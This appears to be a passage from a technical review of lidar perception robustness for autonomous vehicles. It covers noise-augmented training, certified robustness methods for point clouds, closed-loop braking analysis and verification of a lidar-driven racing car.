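If a tester trains and tests a detector with the same noise program, a higher score shows only that the detector has learned to handle that program's output. For example, much of the effect of simulated rain on KITTI may come from how the program handles intensity. A detector trained on such scans could recover much of the lost AP by learning to ignore intensity, yet be no better in real rain.

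The corrupted benchmarks avoid this problem as long as developers keep the benchmarks' corruptions out of the training data. If developers train on those corruptions, the scores no longer measure robustness to unfamiliar noise. *RoboFusion* (2024) notes that one of two benchmarks, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, corrupts only the validation scans. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* likewise trains on clean scans and tests on *Robo3D*'s corruptions without fine-tuning.

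A better test holds some kinds of noise back:

1. Group the noise programs by what they do to the points, for example moving them, deleting them or adding false ones. The names are unreliable. *Robo3D*'s "motion blur" is Gaussian jitter, so it can't serve as a held-out test for a detector trained on Gaussian noise.
2. Train one detector on all groups except one, and test it on the group left out. Repeat this for each group, with several trained copies each time.
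3. Train two comparison detectors for the same number of steps, one on clean scans only and one on the group left out.
4. Choose all settings, including the strength of the training noise, without looking at results on the group left out.
5. Test the finished detectors on clean scans and on real degraded scans.

The comparison detectors show how much of the gain carries over to noise that a detector hasn't seen. Suppose the clean-trained detector scores 60 on displaced points, the one trained on displaced points scores 70, and the one trained on every other kind of noise scores 62. Then only 2 points of the 10-point gain, or a fifth, carry over.

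*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* includes a matrix of this type, which crosses the noise used in pretraining with the corruptions used in testing. It measures how well the network reconstructs its data, though, and not how well it detects objects. None of the training studies in this section carries out the whole design:

| Study | Noise in training | Noise in testing | Held out? |
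|---|---|---|---|
| Darabi and colleagues | Removed points, Gaussian noise | Same two kinds | No |
| Han and colleagues | Six corruptions at one severity | Same six, same severity | No |
| Pham and colleagues | Shifts of up to 2 cm | Same shifts | No |
| Li and colleagues | Changes to parts of objects | 25 simulated corruptions | Mostly |
| *Robo3D* | Random deletion, varied voxel size | Eight simulated corruptions, several of which delete points | Partly |
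| Hahner and colleagues, fog | Simulated fog | Real fog | Yes, real scans |
| Hahner and colleagues, snow | Simulated snow or fog | Real snow | Yes, real scans |

Han and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their detectors in real bad weather.

### From simulated weather to real weather

Hahner and colleagues trained both sets of detectors on clear recordings from STF, a dataset that also contains real fog and snow. In the fog study, they added simulated fog of random density to the training scans. The table gives AP for cars, with a required overlap of 50%:

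| Detector | Clear weather, ordinary training | Dense fog, ordinary training | Dense fog, trained on simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

All five detectors improved, and their clear-weather AP changed by less than a point. But the training recovered only 3% to 13% of the difference between clear weather and dense fog. For pedestrians, three detectors gained 2 to 5 points and the other two each lost about 1 point. An older, cruder fog simulation produced 43% to 76% of the gain for cars, so a large part of the benefit doesn't depend on simulating the physics exactly.

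The snow study is the more informative of the two, because it also tested training on the wrong weather. These figures are averages over the seven detectors, with the stricter overlap of 70% for cars:

| Added to the training scans | AP in real heavy snow | AP in clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9 | 42.8 |
| Simulated fog | 36.6 | 42.1 |
| Snow simulated with LISA | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| Hahner and colleagues' snow and wet roads | 38.0 | 42.8 |

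Training on fog didn't help detectors in real snow, and neither did training on snow simulated by LISA, the program used for many of the simulated snow and rain scores in earlier sections. A detector trained on LISA snow could therefore do well on a LISA snow benchmark without being any better in real snow. Training on Hahner and colleagues' own simulation improved all seven detectors, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. They averaged three training runs for each result but didn't publish the spread, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

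*Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) retrained detectors on simulated rain and tested them on real rainy scenes from the Waymo dataset. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* studied camera images and found that models that did better on synthetic corruptions also did better in real rain, snow and fog. One successful method was to change the visual style of the training images, which doesn't copy any particular weather. This is some evidence that robustness can carry over, although camera images and lidar scans degrade in different ways.

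Developers can't collect or simulate every condition in advance. *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026) argues that adapting a network to one known kind of weather doesn't prepare it for others, and trains its network only on scans from normal weather. Even a detector that generalises well can't recover an object whose points are gone. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) observes that current remedies often achieve little once the lidar's geometry is badly corrupted, and adds radar, which works better than lidar in bad weather.

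## Proving that a network's output survives bounded noise

Researchers mainly use two methods to certify that a neural network's output stays correct under every perturbation in a specified set. Bound propagation calculates bounds on the outputs that a given range of inputs could produce, while randomized smoothing takes a vote over the network's outputs for noisy copies of one input. Both work on point clouds, but mostly for networks that classify single objects, and the perturbations they cover are often unlike a lidar's real errors.

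### Pushing a range of inputs through the layers

Bound propagation replaces each input number with an interval, then calculates, layer by layer, an interval that is sure to contain the result. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and two neurons, a and b. It reports a car if its score is above zero:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)

score = a − b + 2.5

| Quantity | No error | Inputs off by up to 0.5 | Inputs off by up to 1 |
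|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2 to 4 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 |
| a | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 4 |
| b | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Score | 3.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 | −0.5 to 6.5 |

With errors of up to 0.5, the score can't fall below 1.5, so the label "car" is certified. With errors of up to 1, the lower bound is −0.5 and the proof fails. But the label is still safe, because the lowest score the network can actually produce is 1.5. The bound is too low because it combines a = 0, which needs x₁ = 2, with b = 3, which needs x₁ = 4.

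Splitting the range of x₁ in two fixes this. The same arithmetic gives a lowest score of 0.5 both when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and when it is between 3 and 4, which proves that the noise can't change the label. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the bounds are loose.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the general rule for a whole layer with weights W. If the input intervals are centred on x with a half-width of ε, the output intervals are centred on Wx with a half-width of |W|ε, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The intervals tend to widen at every layer, so plain interval arithmetic is often useless for deep networks. Better tools track how neurons depend on the same inputs, and split the problem where the bounds are still too loose.

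The best tools now handle some large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists one benchmark network with 138 million parameters and another with 1.2 million input values. None of the benchmarks is a lidar detector, and the closest are simplified camera detectors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one as a shrunken version of the YOLOv2 detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. It passes if at least one box keeps predicting the object.

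A proof can also fail to match the software it describes. Ladner and colleagues point out that many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An output very close to the decision boundary can therefore change even though the proof is mathematically correct.

3DCertify, also known as DeepG3D, was the first bound-propagation tool for point clouds. *3DVerifier* (2022) describes it as too slow for large networks and offers a faster method for the PointNet classifier.

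### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with networks of any size. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Make some copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every coordinate. Run the network on them and note the most common label.
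2. Make a larger, fresh set of noisy copies and count how often the network gives that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence limit p for the label's true probability.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with a guaranteed radius R. Otherwise, give no answer.

The radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard Gaussian variable falls below 2.33 in 99% of draws.

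R limits the total displacement, the square root of the sum of the squared distances the points move. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a total displacement of d reduces the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With σ = 0.1 m and p = 0.99, a displacement of 0.1 m could reduce the probability to 91%, and a displacement of 0.23 m could reduce it to 50%, where the label might lose its majority.

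The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, so a vehicle that relies on it has to run the vote on every input. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from a sample. With the usual error limit of 0.1%, a system that classified 20 objects ten times a second could produce a wrong radius every five seconds. The system couldn't identify which guarantees were invalid, although the labels might still be correct.

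### A certificate that leaves out ordinary noise

In the example, R is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 m for the whole object, and all of its points share that allowance. For an object with 1,024 points, the certificate covers some surprising changes and leaves out some ordinary ones:

| Change | Total displacement | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| One point moves 20 cm in any direction | 0.20 m | Yes |
| Every point moves 0.7 cm | 0.22 m | Yes |
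| Independent range noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm | About 0.64 m | No |
| Every range is 2 cm too long | 0.64 m | No |

Using more copies hardly helps. If about 690 copies all get the same label, p is 0.99 at 99.9% confidence. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R rises only to 0.38 m, and reaching 0.64 m would take about 90 billion. Raising σ to 28 cm would also bring R to 0.64 m, but only if the network still gave 99% of the noisier copies the same label.

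Even so, the 2 cm range noise is probably harmless. The network gives the same label to 99% of the voting copies, whose noise has a total displacement of about 5.5 m. Range noise with a total displacement of 0.64 m could change the vote only if it pointed in an unusually harmful direction, and random noise rarely does.

A tester can limit the risk that a noisy scan loses the vote. Suppose the network correctly labels 99% of copies that contain both the range noise and the smoothing noise. A noisy scan loses the vote only if at least half of its copies are mislabeled. Since 1% of all copies are mislabeled, at most 2% of noisy scans can lose the vote. This is weaker than a worst-case guarantee, but it covers the noise that the lidar actually produces.

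The problem comes from choosing a perturbation set for mathematical convenience. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so total displacement is the natural measure and the formula for R is simple. A lidar's range noise moves every point, but only along its ray. The certificate therefore covers a single point moving 20 cm sideways, which range noise can't cause. It doesn't cover the range noise in every scan, because the total displacement across all points exceeds R.

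A limit on the error in each measurement is closer to what a sensor's data sheet specifies, but smoothing gives only weak guarantees for such limits. In the example, it could guarantee the output only for errors of up to 0.42 cm in each of the 3,072 coordinates. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes these small radii to a theoretical limit of the approach.

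Bound propagation works better with a separate limit on each range error, but Gaussian noise has no maximum. The limit would have to be 8.8 cm to contain all 1,024 errors in 99% of scans. The proof would then also have to cover a scan in which every point was off by 8.8 cm in its most harmful direction, which independent noise would almost never produce.

A simple check is to draw 1,000 noisy scans from the sensor's measured noise model and count how many fall inside the perturbation set. In the 0.23 m example, none would.

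Knowing how the network behaves can remove part of the mismatch. Schuchardt and Günnemann show that if a classifier's output doesn't depend on an object's position, any movement shared by all the points can be subtracted before measuring the displacement. A 2 cm bias in every range moves the points of a nearby car almost in parallel. For a car 10 m away, subtracting the shared movement would reduce the total displacement from 64 cm to about 4 cm, well within the certified limit. It would hardly reduce the displacement from noise that is independent at each point.

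Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, report much larger guarantees than smoothing provides. Their method, FreqCert, sorts an object's points into 32 overlapping groups according to their role in its overall shape, classifies each group and takes a majority vote. On ModelNet40, it certified some objects up to a total displacement of 0.12, while smoothing certified none beyond 0.02. The smoothing baseline was probably weak, because it used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the objects were scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1, as is usual, that much noise would destroy most of their shape.

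The FreqCert formula limits how many groups can gain or lose points, but points also move within groups, and the formula doesn't account for how this affects the classifier. It also allows 15 of the 32 groups to change their vote, which is safe only if all 32 agreed to begin with. The 0.12 figure is therefore not a guarantee without further assumptions.

### Points that appear or disappear

Smoothing with Gaussian noise moves points but never adds or removes them, so its certificate doesn't cover missing or spurious returns. Methods that vote over subsets of the points can cover such changes.

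PointGuard, an earlier method, classifies many random samples of an object's points and takes a majority vote. A few false points appear in only some of the samples, so they can change only some of the votes. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random samples with fixed groups. A hash function, which turns a point's coordinates into a seemingly random but repeatable number, assigns each point to exactly one group. An added or deleted point can therefore affect only one group, and a modified point can affect at most two, its old group and its new one.

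If the winning label has M₁ votes and the runner-up has M₂, the guarantee covers up to

t = (M₁ − M₂) / (2τ)

changed points, rounded down. Here τ is 1 for additions or deletions and 2 for modifications, and M₂ counts as one higher if the runner-up would win a tie. With 100 groups, 80 votes for "car" and 15 for "van", the label survives any 32 added points, any 32 deleted points or any 16 modified points. Each affected group can take a vote from "car" and give it to "van", which is why the formula divides by two.

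Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test objects that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies against changes of a given size. On ModelNet40, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% against any 50 changed points, while PointGuard and randomized smoothing both had 0%. PointCert's guarantee is also certain, whereas the guarantees from the other two methods have a small chance of being wrong. PointCert's drawback is that the classifier has to recognise an object from a small fraction of its points, so it needs training on such fragments or a second network that fills in the missing shape.

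A certificate for fifty points might cover a few false echoes, but not a large loss of returns, such as the 60% of an object's points that SORBET removes to imitate black paint. Range noise is an even bigger problem. Changing a coordinate by a millimetre changes its hash value, so a scan with slight noise on every point counts as one in which every point has been modified. PointCert's certificate covers a few points with large errors when the rest are exact, but a real scan may contain both large errors and ordinary noise.

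### Rotations, twists and tapers

Turning a 4.7 m car by 10 degrees moves its bumpers by about 40 cm. If its 1,024 points move 25 cm on average, the total displacement, measured as a Euclidean norm, is about 8 m, far more than any certificate of the kind described above covers. But the angle alone describes the whole change. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) therefore adds the smoothing noise to the angle instead of the points, and takes a vote over copies of the object turned by random angles.

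The same formula applies to rotation about a vertical axis, with σ and R now in degrees, but the number of points no longer matters. If the random angles have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and 99% of the copies get the same label, the guarantee covers rotations of up to 5 × 2.33 ≈ 12 degrees.

Other changes, such as tapering an object so that it narrows towards one end, take more work to certify because two tapers in a row don't equal one larger taper. TPC therefore checks a grid of taper strengths and uses ordinary point smoothing to cover the gaps between them. The number of grid steps grows with the square root of the number of points.

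TPC's certified accuracy was 69.2% for all rotations of up to 10 degrees about any axis. For twists of up to 20 degrees about the vertical axis, it was 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for DeepG3D. The guarantees differ, though, because DeepG3D uses bound propagation to prove its result for the network itself, while TPC's result applies to the vote and holds with 99.9% confidence.

Certifying robustness to rotation is useful because cars face in many directions and a badly mounted lidar tilts the whole scene. Twisting is much less relevant to driving, so the high score for twists shows that the method works but adds little evidence about a vehicle's lidar.

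### Why detectors are harder to certify

All the certified accuracies above are for single-object classifiers. Chu and colleagues don't need to certify position or size, because the usual preparation centres each object and scales it to a standard size. A detector can't do this because it hasn't found the objects yet. It also has several features that complicate a proof.

A certificate for a scene has to hold for every object at once. If each of 50 certificates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 5%. Fischer and colleagues found that, in networks that label every point or pixel, a single unstable point could spoil the result for the whole scene. They correct the statistics for the number of tests and leave unstable points unlabeled. That works for a map of labels, but a vehicle can't safely ignore a pedestrian whose label is unstable.

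The number of boxes can also change from one noisy copy to the next, so the method has to match the boxes that belong to the same object before combining them. For camera detectors, median smoothing combines boxes by taking the median of each coordinate over many copies. According to *LipSSD* (2026), the developers of median smoothing ran the network 2,000 times for one detection. At the 12.7 ms per scan that Han and colleagues measured for SECOND, 2,000 runs in sequence would take about 25 seconds, compared with a real-time limit of 0.1 seconds.

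The smoothing formula assumes a fixed number of points. Real scans gain and lose points, and a detector may also drop some when a cell is too full. None of the methods above provides a single certificate that covers both moving and disappearing points.

Voxel detectors, and pillar detectors such as the one in *PointPillars* (2018), sort the points into cells. This step is hard for bound propagation because a point that crosses a cell border abruptly changes the contents of two cells. With 10 cm cells and errors of up to 2 cm in either direction along one axis, about 40% of the points could fall in either of two cells. A car with 1,000 points would then have about 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements. A tool can't check them one by one, and bounds that cover them all at once are likely to be loose. Smoothing avoids this difficulty because it uses only the network's outputs.

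A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes any others that overlap it too much. The PointPillars version in *Deep Learning-based Cooperative LiDAR Sensing for Improved Vehicle Positioning* (2024) uses an overlap limit of 50%. Suppose box B overlaps both A and C by more than the limit, but A and C overlap each other by less than the limit. If B has a confidence of 0.81 and the others have 0.80, only B survives. If noise lowers B's confidence by 0.02, to 0.79, A and C survive instead, and the detector reports two objects rather than one.

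*VerifIoU* (2024) addresses a simpler case, a camera detector that outputs a single box around a runway. It works out how far each edge of the box could move, then calculates the worst possible overlap with the true box. Bounding the intersection and union separately gives a loose result, as in the two-neuron example. If a box matches a car 4.73 m long and each end can move by up to 20 cm, dividing the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union gives an overlap of 84% along that axis, although no single box can have both. The true worst case is 92%. *VerifIoU* offers a tighter calculation that treats the overlap as one function, but leaves non-maximum suppression to future work.

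A different approach is to build a network whose output can't change much when its input changes slightly. *LipSSD* limits how much most layers of a camera detector can amplify a change in their input. On KITTI images, an attack on box positions reduced a standard detector's mAP from 80 to 28, but reduced the restricted detector's only from 77 to 70. These test results don't certify the detector's robustness, partly because the final layer that places the boxes has no such limit.

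### The largest certified lidar system

Certificates for full 3D detectors are rare, and those from 2025 and 2026 don't appear to go beyond COMMIT, an earlier system. FreqCert covers only single objects, and the 2026 competition includes no lidar detector. *LipSSD*, from July 2026, describes formal proofs for camera detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certified four full-size detectors, including two that combine lidar with a camera. They used the CARLA simulator to place one car in front of the vehicle, then turned it by up to 30 degrees either way or varied its distance from 10 to 15 m. Each kind of change had 62 scenarios. For the confidence guarantee, the detector had to report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 throughout the range. For the overlap guarantee, its box had to overlap the true one by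 at least 50%. The table gives the share of scenarios certified, with 95% confidence:

| Detector | Input | Turned up to 10°: confidence | Turned up to 10°: overlap | 10–15 m away: confidence | 10–15 m away: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 89% | 100% | 61% | 48% |
| Focals Conv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

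Some of the zero certification rates reflect real failures, and others come from loose proofs. When Huang and colleagues searched for the worst angle within 10 degrees, SECOND's confidence fell below 0.8 in every scenario. In the same search, Focals Conv's box passed the overlap test in every scenario, but the proof certified none of them.

CLOCs did best overall, but the table reports results for confidence and overlap separately. For changes in distance, CLOCs' figures correspond to 38 of the 62 scenarios certified for confidence and 30 for overlap, so as few as six may be certified for both. The scenes were also easy. All four detectors scored 100% AP on the unaltered simulated data, whereas on KITTI the two fusion detectors score 81% and 85% for cars and MonoCon scores only 19%.

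The proof depends on the assumption that the sensor data change no more between two neighbouring angles or distances on the grid than they do at the ends of that interval. Huang and colleagues checked this only by experiment. The method is also slow. Each 0.1-degree step requires 1,000 noisy copies, and the full range of angles requires 600,000. At SECOND's speed, processing them would take about two hours per scenario, so the method is practical only before the vehicle goes on the road.

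COMMIT covers changes in the car's position and orientation, not errors in the lidar. Extending it to range noise would bring back the problem of total displacement on a larger scale. Range noise of 2 cm on a scan of 100,000 points adds up to a total displacement of 6.3 m, which is 25 times the 0.25 smoothing noise used for the rotation tests, if that figure is in metres. With 1,000 copies, the guarantee can't cover more than about 2.7 times the smoothing noise. Covering ordinary range noise would therefore require moving every point at random by about 2.3 m along each axis, which would make cars unrecognisable.

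## Testing and verifying the whole driving loop

Detection scores and certificates apply to single scans, but a vehicle acts on a long series of them. The harm from a detection error depends on how long the error lasts, how close the object is and how the tracking, prediction and braking software respond. A closed-loop test includes these factors, because the vehicle's own steering and braking affect what its sensors measure next.

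### From missed detection to collision

Most self-driving vehicles have a tracker, software that links detections from one frame to the next and estimates how each object is moving. If the detector misses a car once, the tracker can predict the car's new position and keep tracking it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a vehicle whose tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. At ten frames a second, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

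A tracker can't help with an object that the detector has never found. Suppose a vehicle with a lidar that scans ten times a second approaches a stopped car, which the detector could first find at 50 m. The vehicle takes 0.4 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². From a speed of v, the distance it needs to stop is

0.4v + v² / (2 × 6)

Each missed scan uses up another v/10 metres.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Consecutive misses before a collision becomes unavoidable |
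|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 12 m | 38 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 25 m | 17 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 41 m | 5 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 62 m | 0 |

At 20 m/s, four misses do not cause a collision. Five lead to a collision at about 4 m/s, and ten to a collision at about 12 m/s. Many trackers also wait for a second or third detection before they accept a new object, which uses up part of this margin.

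Recall doesn't show whether a detector misses the same car several scans in a row. If a detector misses each car in 10% of scans, independently at random, its recall is 90%, and the chance that it misses a car in five given consecutive scans is 1 in 100,000. A detector that always finds nine cars out of ten and never finds the tenth, perhaps because it is black, also has a recall of 90%, but the vehicle would hit the tenth car if it were in the way.

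Errors in distance matter too. In the braking model of *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), the vehicle brakes fully once its estimate of the distance to the nearest object falls below a threshold. At 20 m/s, a threshold of 45 m leaves 3.7 m to spare, and the vehicle can travel 2 m of that while waiting for the next scan. Range noise of 2 cm is negligible here. But in the 2024 version of their study, Pham and colleagues found that SORBET's small changes moved one of Apollo's boxes by 5.9 m along one axis. If an error that large put the box beyond the real car and lasted from scan to scan, the vehicle would brake too late. Raising the threshold adds margin but also makes the vehicle brake for more distant false detections.

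Some measures come closer to counting harm. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) calculates recall separately for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision and for those that could collide with the vehicle. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) runs a braking controller on the output of several perception systems, over 155 simulated routes with three random seeds each. It counts the times the vehicle failed to brake when it should have, the times it braked hard unnecessarily, and the runs with a preventable collision.

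Side and rear impacts don't count as preventable, and neither do collisions in which the need to brake arose less than v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact (3.7 seconds at v = 20 m/s). Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on these routes, so a count of all collisions would have been a poor measure of perception. The experiment measures braking behaviour, and *Check Your Blind Spots* explicitly doesn't treat it as a measure of driving safety.

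### How small errors affect predicted paths

Pham and colleagues also tested how detection errors affect a vehicle's predictions of where other road users will go. They measured how far SORBET's small changes moved the boxes from Apollo's detector, for obstacles within 10 m. They then shifted the true positions of road users by similar amounts and ran two prediction programs on the result. They tested Trajectron++, a research model, on 150 nuScenes scenes, and Apollo's own predictor in a simulation with one other car.

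Even in the worst 1% of cases, an 8 cm shift in every frame moved Trajectron++'s final predicted position by only 8 cm. The same shift in every third frame moved it by 21 cm, probably because a sudden jump resembles a change of speed. A car in the middle of its lane has about 1 m of room on each side, so errors of this size would rarely put its predicted position in the wrong lane.

An outdated position changed the prediction more. When Pham and colleagues replaced one position with the one from the previous frame, the final predicted position shifted by more than 1 m on average along each axis, and by more than 8 m in the worst 1% of cases. The effect would probably be smaller on a real vehicle. nuScenes has only two labelled frames a second, so if the test used those, a car at 10 m/s would have moved 5 m between frames, compared with 1 m at ten scans a second.

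The Apollo results are hard to believe. A shift of 6 cm on one axis and 2 cm on the other, applied to every frame, moved the final predicted position by 22 m along the road, but a shift of 5.9 m and 3.2 m moved it by only 0.4 m. A constant shift doesn't change a car's apparent speed, so differences between simulation runs are a more likely cause than the shift itself. Pham and colleagues ran the unaltered simulation twenty times but don't report how much those runs differed.

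They also caution that a bad prediction won't necessarily cause harm, because Apollo updates its predictions and plans frequently. Their experiment can't give a collision rate for lidar noise, because they switched off Apollo's perception software in the simulation and added the errors afterwards.

### Noise, delay and dropped scans together

Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, tested a closed driving loop in a simulator for one-tenth-scale racing cars. The car had to overtake a slower one using a flat lidar scan. They added Gaussian range noise of 5 cm, delayed every scan by 200 milliseconds, and dropped 30% of scans, repeating the last good one each time. They then added false near returns to 0%, 20% or 40% of scans. In each affected scan, 12% of the beams in a 40-degree forward cone showed a false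 obstacle 10 cm away.

Elgouhary and El-Wakeel compared two ways of controlling the car. The first uses a small network to blend the commands of a route follower and a controller that steers towards open space. The second simulates up to 17 steering choices and rejects any that pass too close to a lidar point. Without added errors, the first completed all ten of its runs and the second completed nine. As false returns increased, the second deteriorated faster, mainly by running out of time or driving too close to the other car. They attribute this to false points making the road look blocked, and to delayed or repeated scans keeping those points in use for longer.

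Delay may matter far more than range noise on the road. A vehicle at 20 m/s travels 4 m in 200 milliseconds, which is 80 times the 5 cm of range noise. If a lidar that scans ten times a second lost 30% of its scans at random, a run of at least five lost scans, which was enough to cause a collision in the braking example, would begin about once a minute.

Every impaired run combined noise, delay and dropped scans, so the study can't show which of them degraded performance. It covers one manoeuvre, with 30 runs per setting. Even 30 successes out of 30 would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel leave tests on a real car for later work.

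### The racing-car proof

A closed-loop test covers only the runs that someone carries out. Reachability analysis instead calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach from a range of starting positions. If no state in the set is a crash, the vehicle is safe in the model.

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) applied this to a real one-tenth-scale car with a lidar. A neural network turned the lidar distances directly into steering commands, and the car drove down a hallway and around a right-angled corner at up to 2.4 m/s. They wanted to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting position in a strip 20 cm wide.

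The proof repeats four steps for every tenth of a second:

1. Take the set of positions and headings that the car could have.
2. Calculate the range of distances that each lidar ray could measure to the walls.
3. Calculate the range of steering commands that the network could produce from those distances.
4. Use equations for the car's motion to find its next possible positions and headings.

The second step caused most of the difficulty. If a ray could hit either of two walls, the proof has to cover both cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Rays almost parallel to a wall are also difficult, because a small uncertainty in heading becomes a large one in distance. For a wall 0.75 m away, turning a ray from 80 to 81 degrees off the perpendicular lengthens it from 4.3 to 4.8 m. The neural network took only about 10% of the computing time.

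The full scan had 1,081 rays, but Ivanov and colleagues could handle only about 40 in their proofs. With 21 rays, they verified seven of twelve controllers. With 41 rays, they had finished all but 2 of the 100 parts of the proof for one of two controllers after 24 hours. With 61 rays, they completed no proofs.

They then drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray controllers, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. They did the full set of runs twice, once with most of the reflective surfaces covered and once with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier than staying 0.3 m away. DDPG and TD3 are the two learning algorithms that trained the controllers.

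| Controllers | Verified? | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained with DDPG | Yes | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Four trained with DDPG | No | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Five trained with TD3 | Yes | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| One trained with TD3 | No | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All twelve | | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

With the surfaces uncovered, one of the two verified DDPG controllers was safe in none of its 10 runs and the other in 2. Two of the unverified DDPG controllers were each safe in 8 of 10 runs.

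The proof applied to a sensor model in which every ray returned the exact distance to a wall. In the real hallway, shiny surfaces reflected some rays away, and the lidar reported open space in those directions. The model contained no such scans, so the proof, though correct for the model, didn't cover them. A few faulty rays remained even with the surfaces covered, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in that setup to them.

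In the covered hallway, verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and unverified ones in 90%, so having a proof made no visible difference. The paper describes verification as strongly correlated with safe driving there, but the results support only the narrower claim that the lidar model was fairly accurate in that hallway. An unfinished proof may just mean that the calculated sets were too loose.

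The difficulty of the proof was more informative than its result. For the five verified TD3 controllers, the tool could divide the starting strip into 0.5 cm pieces. It needed 0.2 cm pieces for the two verified DDPG controllers, which were the two that failed in the uncovered hallway. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for smaller pieces as a sign of sensitivity to small changes in the input.

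A simple noise test also identified the weak controllers. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays around the corner in simulation, four of the controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car with the surfaces uncovered, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of 10. The team chose which rays to remove after seeing the pattern in real crashes, so this wasn't a prediction. They also tried to train a controller that could tolerate the missing rays, but failed.

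### Learning the missing rays from real scans

One response is to add the real sensor's faults to the model. Waite, Robey and colleagues did this in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), using 115 recorded runs from the racing-car experiment. They estimated the car's position at each moment, calculated the ideal scan for that position, and marked every ray whose real reading differed too much from the ideal one. They then trained a network to predict which rays would fail at each position. In the model, each failed ray returns the lidar's maximum range.

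They also trained a second network to repair faulty scans before they reached the controller. With both networks in the loop, they proved that one of the TD3 controllers would take the corner safely from any starting position in a 20 cm range. The proof had 8,236 parts that averaged about three hours each, a total of 2.8 years of processor time.

The proof now depends on the learned noise model, and the evidence for that model is mixed. Waite and colleagues trained it on all 115 runs and kept none back for testing. They compared each controller's share of safe runs on the real car and in simulation, without the repair network. For the noise model used in the proof, the two shares differed by 15 percentage points on average. Some of that is chance, since there were only about ten real runs per controller. But the simulation overstated the share of safe runs for all four controllers that crashed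 in most of their real runs. One of them was safe in 40% of real runs and 88% of simulated ones.

Waite and colleagues also write that the earlier study verified all twelve controllers, but that study's results list seven. They haven't yet driven the real car with the repair network.

The approach assumes that rays will fail in the same places and the same way as in the recordings. A metal cabinet moved into the hallway could make that assumption false without changing the shape of the walls much.

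### Statistical bounds on perception error

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) verifies a racing car that uses a network and a filter to estimate its heading and position relative to a planned path. The proof needs only a limit on the error in that estimate, so it avoids modelling individual rays.

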